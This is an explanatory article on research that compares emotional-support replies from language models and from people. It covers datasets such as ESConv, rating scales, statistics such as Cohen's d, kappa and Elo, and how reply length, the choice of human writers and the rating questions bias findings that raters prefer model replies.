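# Comparing emotional-support replies from language models and from people: what raters prefer and how the method biases the result

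## How a comparison between human and model replies is made

Researchers usually compare emotional support from people and from large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) using short texts. Someone describes a problem, a person and a model each write a reply, and other people judge the replies, usually without knowing who wrote which. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, a critical article in the journal Perspectives on Psychological Science, describes this as the design behind recent claims that AI is better than people at providing empathy. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that the models' replies usually get higher ratings. The meaning of those ratings depends on choices the researcher made before the raters saw the replies.

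Below, "seeker" means the person who describes a problem and wants support, and "supporter" means the person or model that replies.

### What a supportive reply is for

Much of this research takes its vocabulary, and often its conversations, from a dataset called ESConv. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built the dataset by pairing crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) as seekers and supporters. They define a conversation as successful if the seeker is less distressed at the end than at the start.

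Liu and colleagues adapted a counselling model by Clara Hill, which moves from exploration to insight to action. Insight means helping people reinterpret their own behaviour and feelings. Liu and colleagues thought this too risky for supporters without much experience, so they replaced it with comforting. In their version, the supporter finds out what is wrong (exploration), shows sympathy and understanding (comforting), and helps the seeker decide what to do (action). The order is a guide, and supporters depart from it when the conversation calls for it. Exploration comes first because a supporter who recommends a walk before learning what happened may give useless or even hurtful advice.

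Within these stages, the supporter chooses among support strategies, which are types of supportive move. ESConv has eight strategy labels, and its supporters picked one before writing each message.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Example | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | asks about the problem | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | repeats the seeker's account more concisely | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |
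| Reflection of feelings | puts the seeker's feeling into words | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | mentions a similar experience or emotion | "I feel the same way!" | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | points to strengths and encourages | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | proposes a step without dictating it | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" | 15.6% |
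| Information | offers facts or resources | Enough sleep before an exam helps students do better. | 6.1% |
| Others | exchanges pleasantries, or anything else | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.1% |

In one ESConv conversation, a student is frustrated because the pandemic has closed their school without warning. The supporter asks why, says the news is upsetting, and says they would have felt the same. When the student brings up final exams, the supporter acknowledges the frustration again and suggests talking to parents or a close friend. The student's self-rated distress falls from 5 to 2 on a five-point scale.

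Across the 1,053 conversations of the first release, the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This drop somewhat overstates how much the supporters helped, because Liu and colleagues used an improvement of at least one point as one criterion for keeping a conversation. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. They were neither clinicians nor a random sample of the public, which matters when a later study uses their messages to represent "humans".

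### The parts of a comparison

Researchers first choose what people and models will reply to. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, chose six abusive social-media comments, three mild and three severe, and asked for advice to the person each comment targeted. Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *HEART*, a benchmark that ranks people and models together, cut ESConv conversations off where the seeker reveals distress or asks for help, and collected new versions of the next supporter message. A dialogue history gives writers more to respond to than a single post does, but it also ties them to what the earlier supporter said, and the point where it is cut largely determines whether a question, comfort or advice is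 the natural next move. Iyer and colleagues also excluded explicit self-harm plans and anything requiring clinical expertise, so their results concern ordinary distress.

The researcher also needs a human baseline, a set of human-written replies to compare with the model's. Bergner and colleagues recruited 604 laypeople, who imagined advising a friend, and 216 mental health professionals, who wrote as if to a patient. Gueorguieva and colleagues paid freelancers with a background in psychology for one study, and for another took the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post. *When AI Gives Advice* also uses top-voted Reddit comments, on the reasoning that a model should have to beat the wisdom of the crowd rather than any stranger's remark. These writers had different reasons to make an effort. For a psychologist, typing a few lines about an anonymous insult for a survey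 is very different from spending an hour with a patient, and the professionals in Bergner and colleagues' study mostly did no better than the laypeople.

The researcher then picks a model and writes its prompt, the instructions it receives. A prompt can specify a role, a tone, a list of strategies or a length, and the human writers may or may not get the same instructions. Gueorguieva and colleagues limited the models to 150 words but set no limit for the human writers. Iyer and colleagues asked both for one to three sentences. The researcher also chooses which of the many possible replies the raters see. Bergner and colleagues collected 3,652 replies from people and four models, then showed participants 54 of them, picked as typical of each type of writer in word count and empathy score. GPT-4o was the only model included in the 54. The models in all these studies date from 2024 and 2025,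 and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

Raters can be third parties, recipients or language models, which are called LLM judges. Third-party raters, who may be crowdworkers, psychology graduates or clinicians, judge replies to somebody else, while recipients judge replies to a problem of their own. Bergner and colleagues' participants fall between third-party raters and recipients because they imagined that a stranger had sent them the insult, waited 20 seconds and then read the replies, though 239 of the 431 had experienced online harassment themselves. Most comparisons are blind, meaning that raters do not learn who or what wrote each reply. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review that pools comparisons in medicine, found blind rating in all but one of them.

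The wording of the question can change which reply scores higher. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares the questions from four rating schemes. One scheme, Perceived Empathy, counts practical advice as support, so a reply full of suggestions gains points, while another, Lend an Ear, marks the same reply down because it treats unsolicited advice as a fault. Asking more questions does not necessarily yield more information. Perceived Empathy has nine, including whether the seeker would feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for, but for eight of them, the expert raters' answers to the other questions predicted over 90% of the variation.

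Raters answer in one of two formats. On a rating scale, often called a Likert scale, they give each reply a number, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The four schemes that Kumar and colleagues examined use three, five or seven points. Ratings show roughly how good each reply seemed, but one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and two good replies can score too close to the top to be told apart. In a pairwise choice, raters see two replies and pick one. This brings out small differences but doesn't show whether both replies were excellent or both poor. Iyer and colleagues also record the strength of each choice, from a slight to a decisive advantage.

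To interpret a preference rate, a reader also needs to know how many replies each participant chose from. In Bergner and colleagues' study, participants saw one model reply and two human ones, and 68% preferred the model's, compared with the 33% expected from random picking.

### From judgments to numbers

The last part of a comparison is aggregation, in which the researcher turns many judgments into one result. With ratings, this usually means comparing averages. Since a gap of one point means little without knowing how widely the ratings scatter, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of that scatter. The result is Cohen's d:

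d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

Bergner and colleagues' participants rated how far they felt heard at an average of 5.43 out of 7 after reading GPT-4o's replies and 4.15 after reading the professionals' replies. Dividing the difference of 1.28 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.56 gives an effect size (d) of 0.82, which is large by the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly drawn rating of a model reply would be higher than a randomly drawn rating of a professional's reply about 72% of the time, and lower about 28% of the time.

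Because d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, it also grows when the spread shrinks. Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had written some of the replies, score all of them for perspective-taking before any participant saw them. The models led the laypeople by d = 4.91. When people rated a selection of the replies on the same quality, the lead was d = 0.62. The gap in points was much wider in GPT-4o's scores (3.5 against 0.8), but GPT-4o also gave the models' replies almost identical scores, which raised d further.

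An average says nothing about whether the raters agreed with each other, and for that researchers report an agreement statistic. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters pick the same reply in 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa suits rating scales because it treats the difference between a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than the difference between a 1 and a 7. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can be used with more than two raters.

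Handbooks label ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement. Kumar and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary and prefer to use experts' agreement on the same question as the benchmark. Their three experts reached a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions, but agreement varied widely. It was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, which experts can see in the text. It was 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings, which is close to what most people mean by empathy and which experts have to infer.

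Many researchers measure agreement on numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between raters. Bergner and colleagues report an ICC of 0.97 between GPT-4o and their lay participants on the severity of the six abusive comments. That is nearly perfect, but the comments came from opposite ends of the severity range, which makes agreement easy.

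Pairwise choices need a different method, especially when there are many writers and not every pair has met equally often. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each writer a single strength and finds the set of strengths that best accounts for all the wins and losses. Researchers often convert the strengths to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings, RA and RB:

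P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

When two Elo ratings are equal, each side has a 50% probability of being preferred. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated side's probability is 1 / 1.56, or 64%. The probability rises to 76% with a gap of 200 points and 91% with a gap of 400. The starting rating, usually 1,500, is arbitrary.

In the HEART ranking, GPT-5 has an Elo rating of 1,612 and the best human replies have 1,510. (Two of the HEART authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model ranks second.) The 102-point gap implies that GPT-5 would win about 64 of 100 comparisons with the best human replies, but this is not a plain forecast of votes, because Iyer and colleagues count decisive wins more heavily than narrow ones. Their table also lists overall win rates, collected separately from LLM judges. GPT-5's is 86%, while its Elo rating implies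 about 66% against an average opponent. Anyone who quotes a win rate from such a table should check whether it comes from the judges directly or from the Elo ratings.

### Four things a study may measure

Studies that report "better support" may have measured any of four things, and a reply can do well on one and badly on another.

A third-party rater can judge how empathic a reply sounds from its text, knowing nothing about the seeker beyond a paragraph. Iyer and colleagues say explicitly that this is what HEART measures. Preference is a less specific measure, since a rater may choose a reply for its advice, clarity or tone. Neither measure necessarily reflects what a reply does. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared models in the role of a friend and in the role of a therapist. In one role, the models endorsed the seeker's view of events more and offered a new view less than in the other,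 but people rated the two roles about equally helpful.

Only the recipient can report how supported they feel. Bergner and colleagues used statements such as "I feel heard", and *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) asked people who had talked to an AI system about something that angered them whether "the interactions made me feel better". ESConv's before-and-after distress ratings are also self-reports. All of these measures record how people feel just after reading or talking.

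Researchers need a follow-up to learn whether the recipient is later better off, and preferably a control group, since many people feel better after a few weeks anyway. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said that they had followed its advice, but the group showed no lasting gain in well-being over people who had only had a casual conversation. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial of a chatbot for people going through a breakup. One month after a single session, distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points among those who used the chatbot and by 7.3 points in the control group, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

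## One comparison step by step: human supporters, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

*Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, May 2025; journal version in *Neurocomputing*, 2026) compares replies by ESConv's human supporters with replies by five models. Two of the models were LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and raters scored both above the human supporters. The study is small enough to follow from start to finish, and it is unusually informative about bias because the raters told the researchers afterwards what had raised their scores.

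### Several strategies in one turn

The study began as a correction to how researchers use ESConv. When supporters wanted to use several strategies, Liu and colleagues had encouraged them to send a separate message for each, with its own label. A supporter might therefore mention a similar experience, offer encouragement and ask a question before the seeker wrote again. But most later researchers defined the task as producing one message with one strategy.

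Bai and colleagues found that this definition fails for 2,525 of 13,767 supporter turns (18%), because those turns use more than one strategy. A turn is everything the supporter sends before the seeker answers. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) divides the conversations somewhat differently, into 15,325 turns, and reports nearly the same share, 17.7%. Most multi-strategy turns combine just two strategies.

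Bai and colleagues therefore changed what a model has to produce:

old task: dialogue history → (strategy, message)

new task: dialogue history → (strategy 1, message 1), …, (strategy n, message n)

The model decides how large n should be. Earlier researchers had concluded that LLMs were poor at emotional support without special training or elaborate prompting, partly because the models relied on a few strategies and rarely made suggestions. Bai and colleagues suspect that the old definition, which allowed only one move per turn, led to this conclusion. A model that used its one move to comfort someone would appear unable to ask questions or give advice.

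Under the new definition, the LLMs did reflect feelings, reassure, ask questions and make suggestions, and DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters. That last finding is weaker than it sounds because Bai and colleagues report absolute counts, and a model that uses more strategies in each reply will tend to have higher counts for most of them. Their raters also didn't see the same models limited to one strategy per reply, so the ratings cannot show that the old definition made LLMs look bad.

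The new task also affects length. The prompt for the LLMs described the eight strategies, gave examples from ESConv, and required the model to name its strategies before writing. It allowed one or more strategies per reply and set no length limit. Each extra strategy usually takes at least a sentence, so the prompt in effect encouraged longer replies. Both LLMs wrote more, but in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 tended to give each strategy its own sentence, while GPT-4o often wrote several sentences under a single label. Their replies averaged about 50 words.

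The human supporters wrote under different conditions from the models. An ESConv conversation ran to about 30 messages over 23 minutes, so a supporter could offer sympathy in one message and ask a question in a later one. A model writing a single test reply cannot leave anything for a later message.

How much longer the model's replies are than the human ones depends on both the model and the set-up. Zhu and colleagues had LLMs add one strategy at a time, up to three. DeepSeek-R1's replies then differed from the human ones by 14 words on average, compared with 24 on one of the two dataset versions that Bai and colleagues used. GPT-5's replies differed by 32 words.

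### The ratings

For the human evaluation, Bai and colleagues drew 25 dialogue histories at random. Each came with six replies: the one the ESConv supporter had actually sent, one from GPT-4o, one from DeepSeek-R1, and one from each of three small models that the researchers had trained on ESConv and called MCC, MTL and CP. They shuffled the resulting 150 replies and gave them to six native speakers with a background in psychology, who answered five questions on a 7-point scale:

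- Fluency: is the reply smooth, coherent and easy to understand?
- Identification: does it capture the seeker's core needs, emotions or dilemmas?
- Comforting: does it show empathy, for instance through acceptance or reassurance?
- Suggestion: does it propose specific and feasible steps?
- Overall: do you like this reply?

The five headings come from Liu and colleagues, whose participants had just chatted with two bots about a problem of their own. The participants compared the bots on questions such as which had explored the situation in more depth and which had comforted them more skilfully. Bai and colleagues instead used the headings to have a third party rate a single reply.

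That change matters most for the three middle questions, which correspond to ESConv's stages of exploration, comforting and action. It is reasonable to expect all three over a whole conversation, but applied to a single reply, the questions reward comprehensiveness, meaning the number of kinds of support the reply covers. A supporter who only comforts, because the seeker has just described something terrible, will lose points for not making suggestions, even if advice at that moment would have been a mistake.

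The table gives the average scores. An asterisk marks a score significantly above the human one.

| Writer | Fluency | Identification | Comforting | Suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 5.24 | 4.76 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| CP | 4.74 | 4.10 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| MCC | 4.92 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 3.68 | 4.12 |
| MTL | 5.70 | 5.02 | 4.66 | 3.74 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5.78 | 5.54* | 5.44* | 4.78 | 5.28* |
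| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.08* | 6.06* | 5.70* | 5.30* | 5.60* |

All thirty averages in the table are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each writer had received fifty ratings. Two of the six raters therefore probably scored each of a writer's 25 replies. Two people can rate the same reply quite differently, as Kumar and colleagues' study showed when its experts had low agreement on some empathy questions.

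Bai and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which differences were larger than chance would explain. The test pairs the scores that two writers received on the same dialogue history, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour one writer. Pairing makes sense because some histories are harder to answer than others. Six writers make 15 pairs, so five questions require 75 tests. Several of these could look significant by chance, so the researchers also applied a correction for false discoveries.

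Bai and colleagues mark each result with letters, and two writers differ significantly on a question only if they have no letter in common. They state that the LLMs significantly outperformed the human supporters on all five questions, but according to their letters this is true only of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o shares a letter with the humans on fluency and on suggestion, so its leads there could be chance. Its lead on suggestion, 0.78 points, is the same as its lead on identification, which is significant, so the differences on suggestion must have been less consistent. They also write that the LLMs were significantly ahead of the three small models on every question, but neither LLM is significantly ahead of MTL on fluency, and GPT-4o isn't on identification either.

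The main result still holds, with both LLMs scoring significantly higher than the humans overall, GPT-4o by 0.86 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.18. The two LLMs do not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

The lower half of the ranking makes the study harder to read as a contest between AI and people, because it suggests that ESConv's human supporters are not a demanding standard. These crowdworkers averaged 4.42 overall, just above the middle of the scale, while MTL, a small model trained on crowdworkers' messages from the same dataset, scored 4.44. CP scored 0.62 points below the humans but shares their letter in the overall column. The test could not tell the two apart with so few replies, which doesn't show that CP is as good as a person.

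Of the three small models, CP was the best at predicting which strategies the human supporter had used and in what order, but the raters liked it least. They liked MTL most, although it predicted the strategies poorly. Bai and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that several sequences of strategies can work well at a given moment in a conversation, and that matching the one in the dataset matters little.

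### Length as a rival explanation

The models' average reply lengths and overall scores were 18.3 words and 3.80 for CP, 26.5 words and 4.12 for MCC, 27.1 words and 4.44 for MTL, 50.4 words and 5.28 for GPT-4o, and 50.1 words and 5.60 for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between length and score is about 0.98, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. On the best-fitting line, replies that are ten words longer score half a point higher.

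That calculation excludes the human replies, but a rough estimate places them close to the line. ESConv's supporters sent 14.1 messages per conversation, averaging 20.2 words each, and Zhu and colleagues count 11.8 supporter turns per conversation in the later, larger release, which gives about 24 words per human turn. The line predicts a score of about 4.1 for a reply of that length and about 5.5 for one as long as GPT-4o's, a gap of about 1.3 points, compared with an actual gap of 0.86. If length had the effect that the line implies, it would more than account for GPT-4o's lead.

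Five data points can't establish that condition, because they form two clusters: three small models that write short replies and two large ones that write long replies. Anything else that separates the clusters will correlate with the scores almost as well as length does. If we replace reply length with a 0 or 1 for whether each system is an LLM, the correlation with the overall score is still 0.94. The LLMs also have far more training data, make fewer odd mistakes and use more strategies per reply, and the raters could have been responding to any of these.

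Within the clusters, the link between length and score is weak. GPT-4o's replies are marginally longer than DeepSeek-R1's but scored lower. MTL's replies are barely half a word longer than MCC's and scored 0.32 points higher. Neither difference in score is significant, and length doesn't seem to explain either one.

The lengths are averages over the whole test set, while the scores come from 25 dialogue histories, so the replies that raters read may have been longer or shorter than average. A correlation between the averages of different systems also doesn't directly show how length and score are related in single replies. To test whether raters reward length itself, we would need the length and score of each of the 150 replies, so that we could compare long and short replies by the same writer.

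One of the paper's published examples shows why length alone can't explain raters' preferences. The seeker, who is on disability benefits and in chronic pain, has just explained that a machine at work trapped their hand. MCC's reply, the longest of the six at 47 words, expresses sympathy, mentions a car crash, and ends with "I also had a lot more pain in my life than you do." CP's, the shortest, asks whether the seeker was in an abusive relationship. Raters seem very unlikely to prefer either reply to GPT-4o's, which has 36 words, or DeepSeek-R1's, which has 31.

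The human supporter's reply to the same message has 28 words. It calls the accident traumatic, acknowledges the pain and suffering, and says sorry. DeepSeek-R1 says much the same, but adds that the chronic pain the seeker had mentioned earlier must feel overwhelming on top of the injury, and asks how the recovery has gone. A rater could reasonably value both the reference to the earlier remark and the question, which keeps the conversation going. DeepSeek-R1's reply is more comprehensive but only three words longer, which is a reason to treat length and comprehensiveness separately, even though they usually increase together.

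Raters told Bai and colleagues that they tended to give higher scores to replies that were long and also appeared comprehensive. These comments are better evidence than the correlation because they describe what the raters thought they were doing. But because the raters mentioned length and comprehensiveness together, their comments don't establish length bias in the strict sense, which means a higher rating for added words that add no support. If the extra words contained a useful question or a workable suggestion, the raters were doing what the questionnaire asked of them. People are also not always right about what influenced them, so experiments that deliberately vary length are a stronger test.

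Zhu and colleagues point out that it was still unsettled at the time whether putting several strategies into one turn is good. They trained two models to do so, and three annotators ranked the resulting conversations ahead of those of a model restricted to one strategy. The average ranks were 1.66 and 2.00 for the multi-strategy models and 2.34 for the restricted one, where 1 is best and 3 worst. But Zhu and colleagues had also trained the multi-strategy models to reason before replying. In the test on single replies, these models used more than one strategy only about 8% of the time, so the extra strategies can't have contributed much to the result.

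Bai and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In their limitations, they write that raters may have favoured longer and more comprehensive replies, so the study may overestimate how effective LLMs are. They add that their raters had a background in psychology but were not trained counsellors or clinicians, who might judge a suggestion's suitability differently. In interpreting the result, they limit the claim that LLMs surpass human supporters to evaluations of this kind, which use replies taken from a dataset, but the abstract omits this qualification.

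They also list judging isolated replies as a weakness, and recommend rating whole conversations or letting people interact with the system. A year later, three of the five researchers and other colleagues scored conversations in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), using a language model to play seekers who resist help or say very little. GPT-4o did badly, but the study included no human supporters, so it doesn't show whether people do any better with such seekers.

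## What raters prefer across studies, and which humans the models were compared with

In Bai and colleagues' comparison, raters scored replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 higher than those from ESConv's crowdworkers. Most researchers who compared other models with other human writers also found that raters scored the models higher. Two reviews pool the results, one for empathic replies in general and one for healthcare.

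### The pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, Gueorguieva and colleagues found that all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples). These may not be 19 separate tests, because a paper with several experiments can contribute several effect sizes that rest on the same few human replies. The meta-analysis is a companion to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a July 2026 review by the psychologist Desmond Ong, who worked on both papers, and three colleagues. The review covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column.

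A newer experiment, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), gave almost the same figure. Its 500 participants rated advice quality at 4.05 when an LLM had written the advice and 3.46 when a person had (d = 0.53).

The healthcare review found a larger gap. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Alastair Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies, all from 2023 and 2024, that compared LLM chatbots with health professionals on questions from real patients. A chatbot scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of the 15. They pooled a slightly different set of 13 studies and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

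As with the 72% for Bergner and colleagues' study, an effect size converts into the model's chance of winning a random pairing, if the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread:

P(model higher) = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An effect of 0.54 gives Φ(0.38), or 65%. An effect of 0.87 gives Φ(0.62), or 73%, matching the healthcare review. So even in healthcare, the human reply would be rated higher in about one pairing in four.

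The healthcare studies behind the average had very different results. Chance does not explain 97% of the variation between them (I²). Individual results ranged from −0.99, where dermatologists beat GPT-3.5, to 2.08, where GPT-4 beat patient relations officers answering complaints. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03 with a between-study variance of 0.19, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about −0.1 to 2.1 for the result of another similar study. That range runs from roughly even odds to a 93% chance that the model's reply is rated higher, so the 73% is a poor guide to how any particular group of clinicians would do.

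Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Seven studies used a curated set of patient questions, and four took theirs from Reddit. In two others, a human expert checked the AI's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so the ratings partly reflect the expert's work. Raters judged written text in all 15 studies, and no rater was the patient who had asked the question.

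Fourteen of the 15 studies also measured empathy with unvalidated questions, often a single item scored from 1 to 5. The exception used the CARE scale, an established ten-item questionnaire about medical consultations, and found ChatGPT 0.15 standard deviations ahead of neurologists, the smallest lead in the pool. That study used just four patient emails, so the small lead may have nothing to do with the questionnaire, but it is a reason to want more studies with validated scales.

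### Crisis responders and selected laypeople against GPT-4

Health professionals answering medical questions have to do more than comfort people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports a more direct test, using four preregistered experiments and 556 raters.

The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. Ten people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, wrote a compassionate reply to each account. Seven students and research assistants then ranked the ten writers, and the researchers kept the five best. For the later experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replied to the same accounts. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account when asked for an appropriate empathetic response, and the researchers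 used all of them without screening for quality.

Raters saw one human reply and one GPT-4 reply to each account. They scored both from 1 to 5 on three statements about compassion, including one on whether the reply reflected the emotion in the account, and then picked the reply that addressed the experience better. In the first experiment, no raters learned who had written each reply. About half did in the second and third experiments, and all did in the fourth.

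| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Human mean | GPT-4 mean | Gap, author hidden | Gap, author shown | Preference for GPT-4 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected laypeople | 54 | 3.50 | 4.08 | 0.58 | – | 0.68 |
| 2 | selected laypeople | 197 | 3.60 | 4.06 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | crisis responders | 247 | 3.47 | 4.08 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 4 | crisis responders | 58 | 3.41 | 3.91 | – | 0.50 | 0.71 |

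When raters didn't know who wrote each reply, they chose GPT-4's over the selected laypeople's 68% of the time and over the crisis responders' 74% of the time. These shares fell to 57% and 62% when raters knew the author. GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings was larger for bad experiences than for good ones in every experiment (0.85 points compared with 0.32 in the first). In the fourth experiment, raters also judged how understanding, validating and caring each reply was, and the gap was widest for caring, where GPT-4 averaged 3.24 and the crisis responders 2.69.

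The formula above isn't suitable for these effect sizes. For compassion in the first experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues report d = 0.73. Because each rater judged both kinds of reply, they divided the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps across raters. The usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the ratings, gives 1.04. Both figures use each rater's average over ten accounts, which removes most of the variation between individual replies. The 0.73 therefore suggests that about 77% of raters gave GPT-4 the higher average, not that GPT-4 would win 77% of single pairings.

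In a supplementary comparison of the two human groups, raters found the crisis responders' replies no more compassionate than the selected laypeople's, and preferred neither. This does not show that training adds nothing, because the laypeople were the better half of their group, while the responders were volunteers who had answered an internal email. Crisis responders also train for telephone calls, in which they can hear a voice, wait, and ask another question, but in this study they wrote a single message to a fictional person.

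The small number of writers is a more serious weakness. With 556 raters, the study could measure quite precisely how these particular replies compare. But only ten people, five in each group, wrote the human replies for all four experiments, and the statistical tests treat only the raters as a sample from a larger population. If two of the five responders happened to write stiffly, the score for "expert humans" would drop, and recruiting more raters would not correct it.

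### What the human writers were trying to do

One of the first comparisons, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, compared a model's replies with those of doctors who answered strangers' questions on Reddit. The doctors wrote unpaid, in their own time, and their replies averaged 52 words. Howe, Fay and colleagues object in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023) that these doctors wanted to pass on medical information briefly and often weren't trying to be empathic.

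Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of the same questions. They asked 1,454 people online to imagine being the patient, and each person read one reply. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60. The published effect size of 0.56 was again calculated from paired differences, here between the two replies to each question. The usual formula gives about 0.83, close to the healthcare average. The chatbot's replies also scored higher when participants believed, rightly or wrongly, that a chatbot had written the reply they were reading.

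Eleven trained students who knew nothing about the chatbot coded the same replies for 13 features. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the doctors' replies scored 2.42 and the chatbot's scored 1.11. The doctors' replies probably seemed rushed because the doctors were in a hurry. Ruben and colleagues say that anonymous volunteers on a forum are unlikely to represent how doctors write to their own patients. They also excluded replies that asked for more information, because a question implies that the conversation will continue. Only 12 of the original 195 exchanges had such a reply, but a careful doctor should often ask first.

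Howe and colleagues compared GPT-4 with newspaper advice columnists, chosen because they were writers trying to be empathic. They took five questions at random from each of ten columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*, and gave them to GPT-4 without asking it to be empathic. About 400 participants each read one question with both answers and said which answer was better and which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. Participants chose GPT-4's answer more often on all five measures.

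GPT-4's answers were also about twice as long as the columnist's, averaging 281 words against 142. Howe and colleagues therefore surveyed another 400 people, this time limiting GPT-4 to the columnist's length, and it again scored higher on all five measures. The published test statistics imply that about 69% of participants found GPT-4's answer more empathetic and 73% found it better. Participants could not tell which answer came from the computer, and 85% said they would want a human to answer a question of their own.

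Professional advice columnists are a much stronger baseline than doctors replying in their spare time. But columnists write for thousands of readers besides the person who asked, and the wit and bluntness that can make a column good can also lower its ratings from people looking for empathy. The writer of *The Ethicist* also has to say what is right, even when the person asking is in the wrong.

Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, paid a research assistant with training in psychology to write whatever would best help each person feel better, in 100 to 150 words, the same range the models had. Writing good replies took so long that the researchers limited this part of the study to 15 Reddit posts. Raters gave the assistant 3.41 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.70 for Mistral and 4.09 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The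 instructions were fair to both sides, but one person wrote all the human replies, so we can't tell whether the assistant was better or worse at the task than most people with the same training.

Gueorguieva and colleagues' freelancers, who had a background in psychology, were a fairer comparison. Their replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than the other two models', which suggests they weren't rushed. Raters scored their replies at 3.71 for empathy and the models' at 4.14 to 4.20. The effect sizes were between 0.37 and 0.45, about half the healthcare average. The gap seems to narrow but not close when the human writers have time, pay and a clear purpose, although the raters and the posts also differed from those in the medical studies.

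The choice of writers changes what a "human" reply looks like. The freelancers mentioned a similar experience of their own in 17% of replies. Redditors did so in 68% of the top-rated comments that Gueorguieva and colleagues used in their second study, perhaps because people often answer a stranger's post when they have been through the same thing. The researchers also counted how often each group used ten kinds of supportive move. The mix differed far more between freelancers and Redditors (a correlation of 0.37) than between older and newer models from the same family (0.85 to 0.89).

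### What "better than experts" means

Comparisons across studies can mislead, because the raters, questions and models differ as well as the human writers. Studies with more than one human baseline avoid this problem. In Bergner and colleagues' study, participants rated the helpfulness of GPT-4o's replies at 3.80, laypeople's at 3.03 and mental health professionals' at 2.64. The professionals were therefore easier to outscore than the laypeople in this study, although a headline that GPT-4o beats professionals would sound more impressive.

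Models can outscore experts partly because one message to a stranger leaves little room for skills such as judging risk or noticing change over weeks. Professionals may also hold back from advising someone they have not assessed, and raters who want practical help may score them lower for it. A study in which a model outscores experts therefore shows that raters preferred its short messages to those of people whose expertise is mostly in other skills. Crisis responders who work by text chat every day would be a harder test for the models than telephone responders.

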